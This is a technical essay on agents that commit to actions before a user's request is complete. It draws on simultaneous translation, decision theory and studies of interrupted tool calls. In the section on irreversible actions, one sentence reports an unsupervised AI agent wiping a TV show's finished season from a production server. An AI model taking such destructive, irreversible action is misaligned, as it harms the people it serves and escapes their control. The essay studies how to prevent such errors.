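# Training agents that must act before the request is complete

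## Acting while the request is still arriving

A simultaneous translator, whether a person or a machine, has to start translating a sentence without knowing how it will end. Software agents built on large language models now often work from incomplete input too. A voice assistant may start a booking while its user is still talking, and a coding agent may edit files before a developer has mentioned every requirement. Such agents make *commitments* based on a *prefix*, the part of the input that has arrived so far. A commitment is an output or action that the agent cannot withdraw, or can withdraw only with some loss.

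Developers often judge these agents by how the whole job turned out. That creates a training problem, because the final judgment has to shape decisions the agent made near the beginning, when it knew much less.

*STACL* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from machine translation. A Chinese sentence reads, word for word, "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". The verb comes last in the Chinese but early in the English translation, "President Bush met with Putin in Moscow". The system outputs "met" after reading only the first four words. Those words don't mention a meeting, but many training sentences with a similar opening had "met" at that point in the translation, so the guess was reasonable. Translators call this *anticipation*, which means producing output before the input that would justify it has arrived. If the sentence had ended with a speech instead of a meeting,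 the system would already have output the wrong verb.

*RASSG* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes the software counterpart. A user asks a voice assistant to schedule something for 3 pm but changes the time to 4 pm before finishing the sentence. By then the assistant has launched a tool call (a request to an outside program) for 3 pm. It can cancel that call for a short while. After that, the 3 pm booking takes effect, and a correct booking for 4 pm does not undo it.

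### Unfinished requests and unfinished plans

In both examples, the *intent* (what the person the agent serves wants done) is incomplete because that person has not finished expressing it. An agent's own intentions can also be incomplete, when it has chosen a goal but not yet worked out the steps. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent acts on something only partly specified.

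The usual account of unfinished plans comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that an agent with limited time and knowledge should not plan everything in detail, because the world will change and the detail will be wasted. Its plans may be partial in time, as when someone has scheduled a morning lecture and an afternoon school run but nothing in between. They may also be partial in structure, as when someone has decided to buy a book but hasn't decided which route to take to the shop or whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* develops the same view at book length, treating intentions as elements of such plans.

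An agent can finish its own plan by thinking, but when someone else's request is unfinished, it can only wait, ask or guess. Two of Bratman and colleagues' points about plans also apply to unfinished requests. First, leaving parts of a plan open can avoid conflicts with other plans. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan merely to buy the book. An agent that has received half a request can likewise commit to whatever the likely continuations have in common and leave the rest open. Second, plans must be stable enough to save the agent from constant rethinking, yet open to revision when something unexpected happens. Bratman and colleagues handle this with a "filter override", a set of conditions under which the agent reopens a settled plan. An interruption by the user would be an obvious condition to include.

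When users interrupt an agent, the new information can be an addition, a revision of a mistaken request, or a retraction of details they no longer want (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *When Users Change Their Mind*). *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the sessions that used the agent Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Pushback includes reports that the code is broken, so only some of it is new information about what the user wanted. The tool call that ends the agent's planning mode makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users often interrupt just as the agent is about to act on its plan, when a change would still waste little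 work.

### Waiting, committing and being scored

Translation and software share a structure that is simple enough to write down. Let the source sentence be the words $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the output $y_1, \dots, y_m$. At each step the translator chooses between READ, which takes in another source word, and WRITE, which emits an output word. Ma and colleagues describe any such schedule by a function $g(t)$, the number of source words read by the time the translator picks output word $t$. It can never decrease, since nobody can unread a word. The probability of the next output word is then

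$$p(y_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{g(t)},\; y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each choice therefore depends on the source prefix and everything the translator has already said. Once the translator has said "met", the English sentence has to continue from there. In the Bush example, $g(3) = 4$ because the system follows a fixed rule (wait-k, with k = 2) that keeps it two words behind the speaker. Ordinary full-sentence translation is the special case where $g(t) = n$ for every $t$.

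*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with nearly the same choices. At each step, the model may call a tool, pause for more information, or give its final answer, while the surrounding software inserts the user's next words as they arrive. Pausing corresponds to READ and a tool call to WRITE. The agents need to act early to reduce *latency*, the lag of output behind input. Voice conversation feels natural only when the delay is under about a second, and reasoning plus tool use can add several seconds.

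Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by scoring what it does, without necessarily showing it the right answer. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has seen. A *trajectory* is one complete run, including everything the agent reads and does, in order. The *reward* is a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. *Outcome feedback* is a single score for the whole trajectory, given at the end, while *process feedback* is a set of scores for individual steps, given along the way.

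Scoring only the outcome leaves out some of what an agent does, as a test by Zou and colleagues shows. They tested agents on websites and, by default, delivered the user's new message after 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run. In one task, the agent must compare walking and driving times to a university. It opens the directions page, fills in a starting point and clicks "Go", and then the user adds that the trip should start from Randyland, a Pittsburgh landmark. In the successful run, the agent changes the starting point, recomputes the route and reports the new difference. In the failed run, it acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the form and reports the old comparison. Zou and colleagues judge success only against the final request, so only the first run passes.

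Yet the early steps were the same in both trajectories. If those results were used as rewards, filling in the first starting point would earn full reward in one trajectory and none in the other, even though it was no better a decision in one than in the other. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a later result. Process feedback would avoid some of the confusion by scoring the form-filling separately, but somebody would have to decide what a good early step looks like.

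A final score can also be too high. If the evaluator checks only that a 4 pm booking exists, an assistant that also booked 3 pm passes. Hu and Wang therefore separately count the runs in which an outdated call takes effect, which they name *stale execution*. They used synthetic speech and simulated tools. In runs where the speaker corrected an initial request, a policy that launched a call as soon as two successive speech-recognition results agreed produced stale executions half of the time.

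### Three grades of commitment

A wrong guess matters more when it is harder to undo. Some early actions are *freely revisable*. Hooper and colleagues let read-only tools run on a guess about the request. If the user's next words make a lookup pointless, the system discards the result, and nothing outside the agent has changed.

Other actions are *repairable with extra work*. If the agent enters the wrong starting point on the map, it has to notice the mistake, edit the field and compute the route again. An interpreter who has said the wrong verb can correct it aloud, but this takes time and tries the listener's patience. Much of what coding agents do is also repairable in this way. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the versions users saved, and the agents or the users overwrote or deleted the rest.

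Other actions are *irreversible*, such as sending a message that the recipient has read. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a drastic case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season.

A single action can move from one grade to another while the user is still speaking. In Hu and Wang's model, a new call launched at time $c$, with running time $\ell$ and a cancellation window $w$, becomes irreversible at

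$$b = c + \min(w, \ell),$$

that is, when the window closes or the tool finishes, whichever comes sooner. The cancellation must also reach the tool and take effect before $b$, so the last useful moment for a decision falls slightly earlier. A correction from "3 pm" to "4 pm" may be cheap or worthless depending on whether it arrives before that moment.

One approach is to let agents act early on guesses but delay any action they cannot undo. Hooper and colleagues sort tools by hand into those that only read and those that change something. The model may prepare, edit or remove a call to the second kind of tool early, but the system does not run it until the user's request has ended and the model has no further changes to make. The idea comes from computer processors, which buffer writes to memory until the instruction behind them is certain. The agent still reasons and looks things up in the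 meantime, so delaying the risky calls preserves some of the time saved. Hooper and colleagues report speedups of 1.3 to 1.7 times with strong cloud models, with a minor loss of accuracy. *Voice Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction and proposes a direct test in which a late phrase invalidates part of the plan and evaluators check whether any external action was taken before the correction took effect.

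This works as long as the system can tell when the request has ended. It is fairly easy to detect the end of an utterance, but not whether the user has finished describing the task. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists among ordinary user behaviours the "late caveat", a condition that the user had all along but mentions only when the agent is about to confirm or execute the plan. A system that releases every held action at the end of a spoken sentence has no protection against a caveat in the next one.

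A step that can be freely revised can also cause problems in practice. A model can easily withdraw a draft answer in a chat, but Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models guessed early and then relied too heavily on their guesses. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) still reports lower scores for all five models tested when instructions arrive in pieces.

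### Translation as a test case, and where it stops being one

Simultaneous translation is convenient for studying early commitment, partly because word order makes guessing hard to avoid. Japanese puts the verb at the end, as does German in subordinate clauses, but English needs it near the start. A translator into English who refuses to guess must often fall far behind. The rest of the sentence also arrives within seconds and shows whether the guess was right. Researchers can create as many examples as they like by cutting translated sentences short at any word and comparing the guess with the known ending. Ma and colleagues had 4.5 million German–English sentence pairs to work with.

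Both sides of the trade-off also come with a number attached. For quality, researchers commonly use BLEU, a score for how closely the output's wording matches human reference translations. For latency, Ma and colleagues proposed *average lagging*, roughly the number of source words by which the output trails the speaker:

$$\mathrm{AL} = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \left( g(t) - \frac{t-1}{r} \right).$$

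Here $r$ is the length of the output divided by the length of the source, and $\tau$ is the first output step at which the translator has read the whole source. The Bush sentence has seven words in each language, so $r = 1$. The system has read two words when it emits its first, three when it emits its second, and so on, which gives an average lag of 2. Waiting for the full sentence gives an average lag of 7.

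Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* that no single measure covers both quality and latency. Anyone training on one reward therefore has to decide how much quality must improve to justify an extra word of delay.

One weakness in comparing translation with software agents is that a wrong word rarely does lasting damage. There are exceptions, such as in courtrooms and hospitals, but the listener usually hears the correction or works out what the speaker meant. Translation therefore provides plenty of evidence about commitments that can be repaired with some effort, but very little about irreversible ones. A policy tuned to make a tolerable number of small mistakes in translation would be a poor model for an agent that can delete files.

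The other weakness is that a speaker seldom changes the message in response to the translation, and often cannot hear it, whereas users of software agents watch what the agent does and react. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often left out preferences, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent's intermediate steps go against them. Several software benchmarks rule this out by design. Zou and colleagues require the first request and the later messages to add up to the original task, and *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) keeps the final requirements the same whether the user gives them all at once or bit by bit. This isolates the effect of timing, but it also means that the user, like a speaker being translated, has a fixed message that does not change in response to the agent's actions.

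It is hard to say how much this distorts things. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common type of user kept a stable goal and corrected the details, and users redirected the goal itself in only about 5 to 8% of sessions. A language model assigned those labels, and the developers were early adopters, but the results suggest that a fixed goal is a fair approximation for much coding work. The details remain open to the agent's influence, so the user's later request is not an independent check on the agent's earlier guess about them. If the agent had put a different toothpaste in the basket, the shopper might have stated a different preference, or none at all. A wrong first choice may even have been useful because it prompted the shopper to say what they wanted.

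## When committing early is worth the risk

To judge whether training has taught an agent when to commit, we can compare its choice with that of a well-informed agent, which knows how likely each continuation is and what each result is worth, but not which continuation will come. This is fairer than judging with hindsight, which the agent didn't have when it chose. Statisticians and economists worked out much of this well-informed agent's best strategy between the 1940s and the 1970s, while studying how long to keep collecting data and whether to build on wild land.

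### Guessing, waiting or staying vague

In the earlier Chinese sentence about President Bush in Moscow, the verb comes last. Suppose that partway through the sentence, the translator believes with probability $p = 0.8$ that the verb will be "met". The translator can say "met" now, wait for the verb, or use a vaguer verb such as "appeared", which would fit a meeting or a speech.

The payoffs here are invented. A correct early verb is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Waiting always gives the right verb, but late, so it is worth 0.9. The vague verb is prompt and never wrong, but it gives the listener less information, so it is worth 0.85.

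Guessing is then worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.80$, the least of the three options, and waiting is best. A guess is worth $p$, so guessing beats waiting only when $p$ is above 0.9.

Now suppose the translator can correct a wrong verb, and the corrected sentence is worth 0.7. The expected value of guessing rises to $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.94$, so guessing becomes the best choice, although the translator knows no more about the verb than before.

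| Choice | If the verb is "met" | If it is another verb | Expected value at $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, no repair | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Stay vague | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Guess, with repair | 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |

If waiting is worth $W$ and a repaired mistake is worth $r$, guessing beats waiting when

$$p + (1-p)\,r > W, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{W - r}{1 - r}.$$

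With $W = 0.9$ and $r = 0.7$, the threshold is two thirds. How confident an agent should be before it commits therefore depends on the penalties for delay and repair.

With these numbers, the vague verb is never the best choice, because waiting is always worth more. If the verb were further off and waiting were worth only 0.8, the vague verb would be best at $p = 0.8$ without repair. Repair removes much of that advantage. At $r = 0.7$, a guess is at least as good as the vague verb whenever $p$ is at least one half, which is always true of the likelier verb when only two are possible. Vague wording is therefore most useful when corrections carry a large penalty or many endings are still possible. Human interpreters also use it, as a later section describes.

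On a graph with $p$ on the horizontal axis, the value of each choice is a straight line, and the best choice at any $p$ is the one with the highest line there. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets this out for any number of options. The lines for waiting and being vague are flat, while the line for guessing slopes up to 1. Repair raises the left end of the guessing line from 0 to 0.7, so it crosses the line for waiting at a lower $p$.

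Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, from the late 1990s, uses the same graph to explain LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment, so it needed one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting. The thresholds depended on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and less harm on a large screen, which lowers it. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week, much as a translator might choose a vague verb.

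### The value of keeping an option open

Part of the value of waiting is that the agent can still choose once it knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this for projects that damage the natural environment, and the economist Claude Henry published a parallel analysis in the same year. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, gives a compact version with two dates. Developing a forest now brings an immediate benefit $B_0$. At the second date, society learns whether a developed forest is a loss ($B_x < 0$, with probability $q$) or a gain ($B_y > 0$). If society could restore the forest, only $B_0$ would matter today. If it cannot, it should develop now only when

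$$B_0 + \frac{q B_x}{1+i} > 0,$$

where $i$ is the discount rate. The extra benefit needed to justify going ahead, $-qB_x/(1+i)$, is the *option value* of leaving the forest alone.

Suppose that $B_0 = 10$, $q = 0.3$, $B_x = -50$ and $B_y = 40$, and ignore discounting. Developing now brings 10, plus an expected 13 later, for a total of 23, so a planner who ignored the chance to learn would go ahead. Waiting lets the planner develop only if the news is good, which brings an expected $0.7 \times 40 = 28$. The option value is $28 - 13 = 15$, more than the 10 that society gains by starting early. As Dasgupta notes, this argument does not depend on risk aversion.

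*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes the premium as the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the decision if possible. The translator would want to take back "met" one time in five. Without repair, each such case loses 1 compared with a correct early verb, so the premium is 0.2, while guessing avoids a delay penalty of only 0.1. With repair, the loss per case falls to 0.3 and the premium to $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, so the guess is worth making.

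Waiting has this value only if it brings information. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing when the ignorance cannot be resolved. A coding agent that waits when the user has nothing to add only delays the work.

Economists often call Arrow and Fisher's premium "quasi-option value". Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes it from the option value that Dixit and Pindyck developed for business investment.

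### Deciding again at every word

So far, the translator has chosen once between speaking now and waiting for the verb, but a real translator can listen to one more word and reconsider. Choosing when to stop observing and act is the subject of *optimal stopping*. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) studied a decision-maker who at each stage either acts or pays to collect more data. Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve later applied this approach to the kind of irreversible investment that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had studied.

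The solution works backwards from the end. Let $G_j$ be the expected value of the best commitment available after $j$ source words, and let $c$ be the cost of hearing one more. The value of being at that point is

$$V_j = \max\{\,G_j,\; \mathbb{E}[V_{j+1}] - c\,\},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the next word might be. The agent commits when the first term is at least as large as the second.

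Suppose the verb is two words away and each word of delay subtracts 0.05, so waiting to the end is still worth 0.9. Suppose the next word has a 60% chance of making "met" certain and a 40% chance of reducing its probability to one half. After that word, the translator says "met" if it is certain and otherwise waits for the verb. This plan is worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.93$, so being able to reconsider adds 0.03. It is the best plan without repair, but guessing immediately is still slightly better with repair, at 0.94.

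On average, the next word does not change the translator's confidence, since $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The word is useful because the translator will act differently depending on what it is. Shaikh (2026) makes this point in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* about a small language model that must decide, partway through an answer, whether to hand the task to a stronger one.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives conditions under which looking only one step ahead works, roughly that once stopping looks better than taking one more step, it keeps looking better at every later stage. Verb-final sentences can easily break this condition. If the next word is a place name that reveals nothing about the verb, a translator who looks one word ahead sees a penalty of 0.05 for waiting and no gain. The translator therefore guesses immediately, which is worth 0.80, when waiting two words would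 have been worth 0.90.

Software agents can ask questions as well as wait. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if that gain exceeds the penalty for bothering the user. One test mixed an animal guessing game, where a correct answer was worth 1, with medical diagnosis, where it was worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method achieved a utility of 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. A fixed threshold does badly here because the same level of confidence may be ample for guessing an animal but too low for a diagnosis. Across all tasks and penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it considers only one question at a time, so it could miss two questions that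 are useful only together.

Calculations like these imply that a question's value depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that earlier frameworks predicted this but did not measure it.

### Good decisions with bad results

Guessing at $p = 0.8$ is the right decision when repair is possible, even though one time in five the translator ends up with a corrected sentence worth 0.7 when waiting would have given 0.9.

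Without repair, waiting is better than guessing because it would earn 0.90 on average over many runs from the same prefix, while guessing would earn 0.80. But guessing earns 1 four times out of five, more than waiting ever does, so anyone who looked at a single run would usually prefer guessing. Even though the averages favor waiting, training on final scores can still move the agent away from the 0.9 threshold, for reasons that a later section explains.

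People also confuse the quality of a decision with its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to participants, along with how they turned out. The participants knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. They still rated the thinking as better when the result was good, even though those who were asked said results should not count. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias. This matters for training because people often provide the scores, and a reviewer who sees a failed booking may mark down a sensible early step that led to it.

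### When the numbers are missing

The standard assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines the problem with the joint distribution of everything the agent might observe "assumed known". A translation system can only estimate these probabilities from past sentences, and its estimates may be badly wrong for a new speaker or subject.

An error in the estimate matters only if it changes the choice. Suppose the true probability of "met" is 0.8 and there is no repair. A translator who believes it is 0.89 still waits and loses nothing, but one who believes it is 0.95 guesses and loses 0.10 on average. Repair also limits the damage from overconfidence. If the true probability is only 0.5, the same guess loses 0.40 without repair and 0.05 with it.

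Shaikh proves a general version of this, in which the gap between the agent's stated probabilities and the true ones limits the extra loss from a stopping rule. The main danger is being "confidently wrong", and better estimates help more than a more sophisticated rule. In Shaikh's experiment with a small coding model that could pass work to a larger one, handing over partway through worked better than checking finished answers at the same cost. The experiment used a constant threshold, so it supports keeping a running estimate of success but doesn't test the full stopping rule.

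The payoffs may be even harder to know than the probabilities. If a wrong action costs $L$ instead of merely earning 0, and repair is impossible, the agent should act early only when

$$p > \frac{0.9 + L}{1 + L}.$$

A loss of 9 puts the threshold at 0.99, and a loss of 99 puts it at 0.999. Two developers who disagree about how bad it is to delete a customer's files could easily choose losses that far apart, and few probability estimates are accurate enough to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999.

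Someone who calls a loss "irreversible" must still decide how heavily to weigh it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that sometimes nothing can restore the earlier situation, or the available remedy is inadequate, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a remedy was enough. The 0.7 for a repaired verb rests on an unstated judgment of this kind, since a listener in court may go on believing the first version. Sunstein discusses a precautionary principle that recommends paying a premium to keep options open, but someone must still choose the size of the premium. Penalties for irreversible actions, discussed in a later section, present the same difficulty.

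The stopping model also assumes that information arrives whatever the agent does. This is nearly true for a translator, because the speaker will reach the verb anyway. It is much less true for an agent serving the shoppers mentioned earlier. If a shopper will not name a brand of toothpaste until the agent picks the wrong one, waiting silently takes time and brings no information. The agent can instead ask, or put something in the basket and see whether the shopper objects.

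*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that counts the expected gain from acting again after a user's correction as part of an action's value. The agent compares this with the value of asking first and acting on the answer. Acting first makes most sense when the user is likely to notice a mistake and the agent can undo it easily. It is a poor choice when the action is deleting a customer's files, because the agent may not be able to restore them.

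## Wait-k and adaptive policies in simultaneous translation

The translator in the previous section knew each verb's probability and compared it with a threshold. A machine translation system has to learn from example translations both how likely each word is and when to write it. The simplest design, *wait-k*, learns only the probabilities and writes words on a fixed schedule, however weak the evidence. Adaptive policies also learn or calculate when to write.

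### Training on prefixes

Ma and colleagues define wait-k by the schedule

$$g(t) = \min(k + t - 1,\; n),$$

where $n$ is the length of the source sentence. The system reads $k$ words, then writes one word for each further word it reads. Once the source has ended, it writes the rest of the translation with the whole sentence in view.

In the sentence about President Bush, the wait-2 system writes "met", "with" and "Putin" before the Chinese verb arrives, so if "met" were wrong, the two words after it would already depend on the mistake.

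*Prefix-to-prefix training* trains the model to translate from partial input. It raises the probability of the human translations in the corpus, where the probability of a whole translation is the product of the next-word probabilities defined earlier. The model predicts each word using only the part of the source that the schedule would have let it read. It learns to guess verbs such as "met" through this same training, without a separate component.

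What the model learns is an average over the ways the sentence could continue. If $c$ stands for the unread remainder, and we leave out the words already written,

$$p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}) = \sum_c p(c \mid \text{prefix})\; p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, c).$$

If 80% of the sentences with this opening have "met" at this point in the translation, a well-fitted model gives "met" a probability of 0.8, which is the $p$ from the previous section.

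Training on full sentences teaches a model to translate a verb it sees, but does little to teach it which verbs tend to follow which openings, because the rest of the sentence is always there to read. When the model receives a prefix, it treats it much like a short complete sentence and writes something that reads smoothly after its own earlier words. Ma and colleagues give an example of a Chinese sentence in which Jiang Zemin expresses a warm welcome for President Bush's visit, with "express" and "welcome" at the end. Their wait-3 model correctly anticipated both words. The full-sentence model on the same schedule produced "jiang zemin meets president bush in china 's bid to visit china".

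Their scores for Chinese to English show how much this mattered at the time. They are BLEU scores against four human references.

| Training | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=7$ | $k=9$ | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes, same $k$ as in use | 34.1 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| Full sentences | 21.8 | 30.2 | 36.0 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 43.2 |

Prefix training raised scores by more than 12 points at $k = 1$ but by only about one at $k = 9$, where the system rarely has to guess. Training that requires too much guessing also does harm, as the model trained at $k = 1$ scored only 15.4 when it could read whole sentences. The best model for a given $k$ was often one trained with a slightly longer wait.

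Later results make the advantage of prefix training look less general. Yang (2021), in *Full-Sentence Models Perform Better in Simultaneous Translation*, ran full-sentence models on wait-k schedules between English and German and from English to Romanian. At $k = 1$ they beat the wait-k baseline in every direction, by 1.1 to 3.6 points. From English to German they stayed ahead throughout, but from German to English, where the verb often comes late, they fell slightly behind at every $k$ from 3 to 9. Apart from the $k = 1$ result, this fits the explanation above, since prefix training should help most when word order forces the system to guess.

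Yang then recalculated the model's internal representation of every earlier output word each time a source word arrived. The output words did not change, but the model could reinterpret them in light of the new input. With this change, the full-sentence model was ahead in German-to-English translation too, with a slightly longer lag. The survey by Liu and colleagues also describes a speech translation model that could follow a wait-k schedule without special training or loss of quality.

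### What forced guesses do to the output

Wait-k models often anticipate words incorrectly even after prefix training. Bilingual speakers judged 100 of Ma and colleagues' translations for each language pair. From Chinese to English at $k = 3$, the system anticipated 2.5% of its words, and 55.4% of those were correct. From English to Chinese, it anticipated 5.8%, and only 18.6% of those were correct. These accuracies are based on few anticipated words, but even 55.4% is below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example with repair, and far below the 0.9 threshold without repair.

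The schedule is partly to blame. When an English sentence ends with a phrase such as "since the founding of new China", the Chinese translation has to put it near the beginning. Ma and colleagues' wait-3 system had not yet read the phrase when it reached that point, so it wrote "in recent years". No small $k$ would have prevented this error, but a good policy would have waited for the end of the sentence.

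Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Simultaneous Translation by Incorporating Pseudo-References with Fewer Reorderings*, measured how often training examples require the model to guess at unread source words. An alignment program links each word of the translation to the source words it translates. The word at position $t$ in the translation is *k-anticipated* if at least one of its source words is at position $t + k$ or later, which wait-k has not yet read. The *k-anticipation rate* is the share of words in the translation that are k-anticipated.

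In one example, the Chinese source reads, word for word, "China 's west have many big mountain", and the reference translation is "there are many big mountains in western china". Under wait-1, the system must write "there" after reading one source word, but the corresponding word, "have", is fourth. "Are", "many", "big" and "mountains" also come too early, so the rate of words written before their source words is 5/8. Under wait-3 only "there" comes too early, so the rate falls to 1/8, and under wait-4 it is zero. *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Tailored Reference* (2023) extends the definition to any schedule by counting an output word as early if it corresponds to a source word beyond position $g(t)$.

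This example can be translated without any of these guesses. "China's west has many big mountains" is less elegant than the reference, but a translator could produce it almost word by word. Whoever wrote the reference had the whole sentence and no reason to keep its word order. Training on that reference teaches the system to write "there are" after "China's", which would be wrong if the sentence went on to say that China's streets are crowded.

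Chen and colleagues traced one error in a model's output to a training example. The source sentence began "after China's entry into the WTO, China and the US, the two countries, will ...", but its English reference started with "the two countries". When the trained model was given a sentence saying that, 295 minutes later, an operation was a complete success, it wrote that "the two countries had a complete success in the operation". It had learned to produce "the two countries" after an opening time phrase, even when the source didn't mention them.

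To fix this, they generated new references with fewer reorderings by running a full-sentence model on a wait-k schedule. Such a model rarely predicts words it hasn't yet read, which had hurt its results in Ma and colleagues' table but here kept the translations closer to the source order. They then added the 40% of these translations with the highest BLEU scores to the original training data. For Chinese to English at $k = 1$, BLEU rose from 29.7 to 32.3, and the share of output words with no counterpart anywhere in the source fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. The model trained on the expanded data also translated the sentence about the operation correctly.

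*Anticipation-Free Training for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2022) reorders the model's internal representation of the source during training, so that no output word depends on source words still to come. The resulting translations were a little less fluent than wait-k's but generally kept the content, whereas wait-k turned one test sentence into "demonstrative is one of the major languages in the world's languages".

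Models produce more unsupported words when they wait for less of the source. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation*, counted output words that did not align with the source read so far. From German to English, these made up 31.28% of the output at $k = 1$, 22.57% at $k = 3$ and 15.21% at $k = 9$, compared with 11.50% when the model read whole sentences. Not all of these words are errors, because a correct early "met" also counts as unsupported and the alignment program makes mistakes. Still, the steady fall as $k$ rises is consistent with the schedule forcing the model to guess.

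Such words depended more on the English already written than on the German source. Zhong and colleagues tried to weaken this dependence during training by sometimes replacing the correct earlier words with the model's own predictions. At $k = 1$, this only reduced the rate from 31.28% to 30.85%.

The models also gave these words lower probabilities. At $k = 1$, unsupported words had an average probability of 0.40, compared with 0.61 for other words. A policy that used these probabilities could have waited in some of the cases when they were low, but wait-k writes on a fixed schedule.

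### Learned controllers

Grissom, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2014), in *Don't Until the Final Verb Wait*, built a controller that chose, after each German word, whether to wait, translate the words so far, or translate them with a predicted next word or final verb added. The system predicted the final verb by combining how often each of 100 common verbs occurred with how well the words so far fitted that verb.

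The system learned by imitation when to act. For each training sentence, a program with access to the whole sentence found the highest-scoring sequence of actions, where the score rewarded accurate partial translations as well as an accurate final one. A classifier then learned to choose the same actions using only the information available at the time. Its mistakes would sometimes lead to situations the program never reached, so training gradually mixed in the classifier's own choices.

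The controller therefore commits when the situation resembles those in which acting early turned out well. The classifier's features include the predicted words and their probabilities, so it can learn to rely on confident predictions. Its mistakes stay in the text. In one example, the German sentence means that something "was renovated yesterday", but the controller had already taken the pronoun as "he" and predicted the verb "designed", so the final translation was "He was designed yesterday". Other wrong predictions did less harm, such as "shown" instead of "presented" for a minister's draft programme, where a reader could still follow the sentence.

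The policy that Grissom and colleagues trained was slightly more cautious than the best possible one, and outperformed both waiting for the full sentence and translating word by word. However, they used an idealised translator that was always right when it received the right source words. Their results therefore concern timing, and a real translation model would have added its own errors.

In *Learning to Translate in Real-time with Neural Machine Translation*, Gu, Neubig and colleagues (2016) added a controller to a neural translation model that had been trained on full sentences and then frozen. The model predicts the next output word from the source words read so far. The controller, a small network, takes the predicted word and the model's internal state as input, and either accepts the word (WRITE) or rejects it and takes in another source word (READ). They used reinforcement learning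 to train only the controller, with scores for quality and delay that a later section discusses.

The controller can reject a bad proposal but not improve it. If the full-sentence model never proposes "met" before it has seen the Chinese verb, the controller can only wait. Ma and colleagues estimate that such a system would have to wait five words in the Bush example, where wait-2 writes "met" on time. When they rebuilt Gu and colleagues' method on a newer architecture, it performed about as well as a full-sentence model run on a wait-k schedule. It tended to read many words in a row and then write many, so listeners would hear long silences followed by bursts of translation. They also found its training very unstable.

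### Learning the moment without trial and error

Reinforcement learning has to try out different schedules because READ or WRITE is an either-or choice. *Monotonic attention* avoids this trial and error by averaging over all the choices. Attention is the weights that a translation model places on the source words when it picks an output word. In the monotonic version described in *Direct Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation with Variational Monotonic Multihead Attention* (2021), the model writes output word $i$ with probability $p_{i,j}$ after reading $j$ source words, and otherwise reads another.

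For the first output word, the probability of writing after exactly $j$ source words is

$$p_{1,j} \prod_{l=1}^{j-1} (1 - p_{1,l}).$$

Suppose the $p$ values after one, two and three words are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of writing is then 0.1 after one word, 0.45 after two and 0.405 after three. Because these chances change smoothly with the $p$ values, training can calculate the average lag and translation loss and adjust the $p$ values directly.

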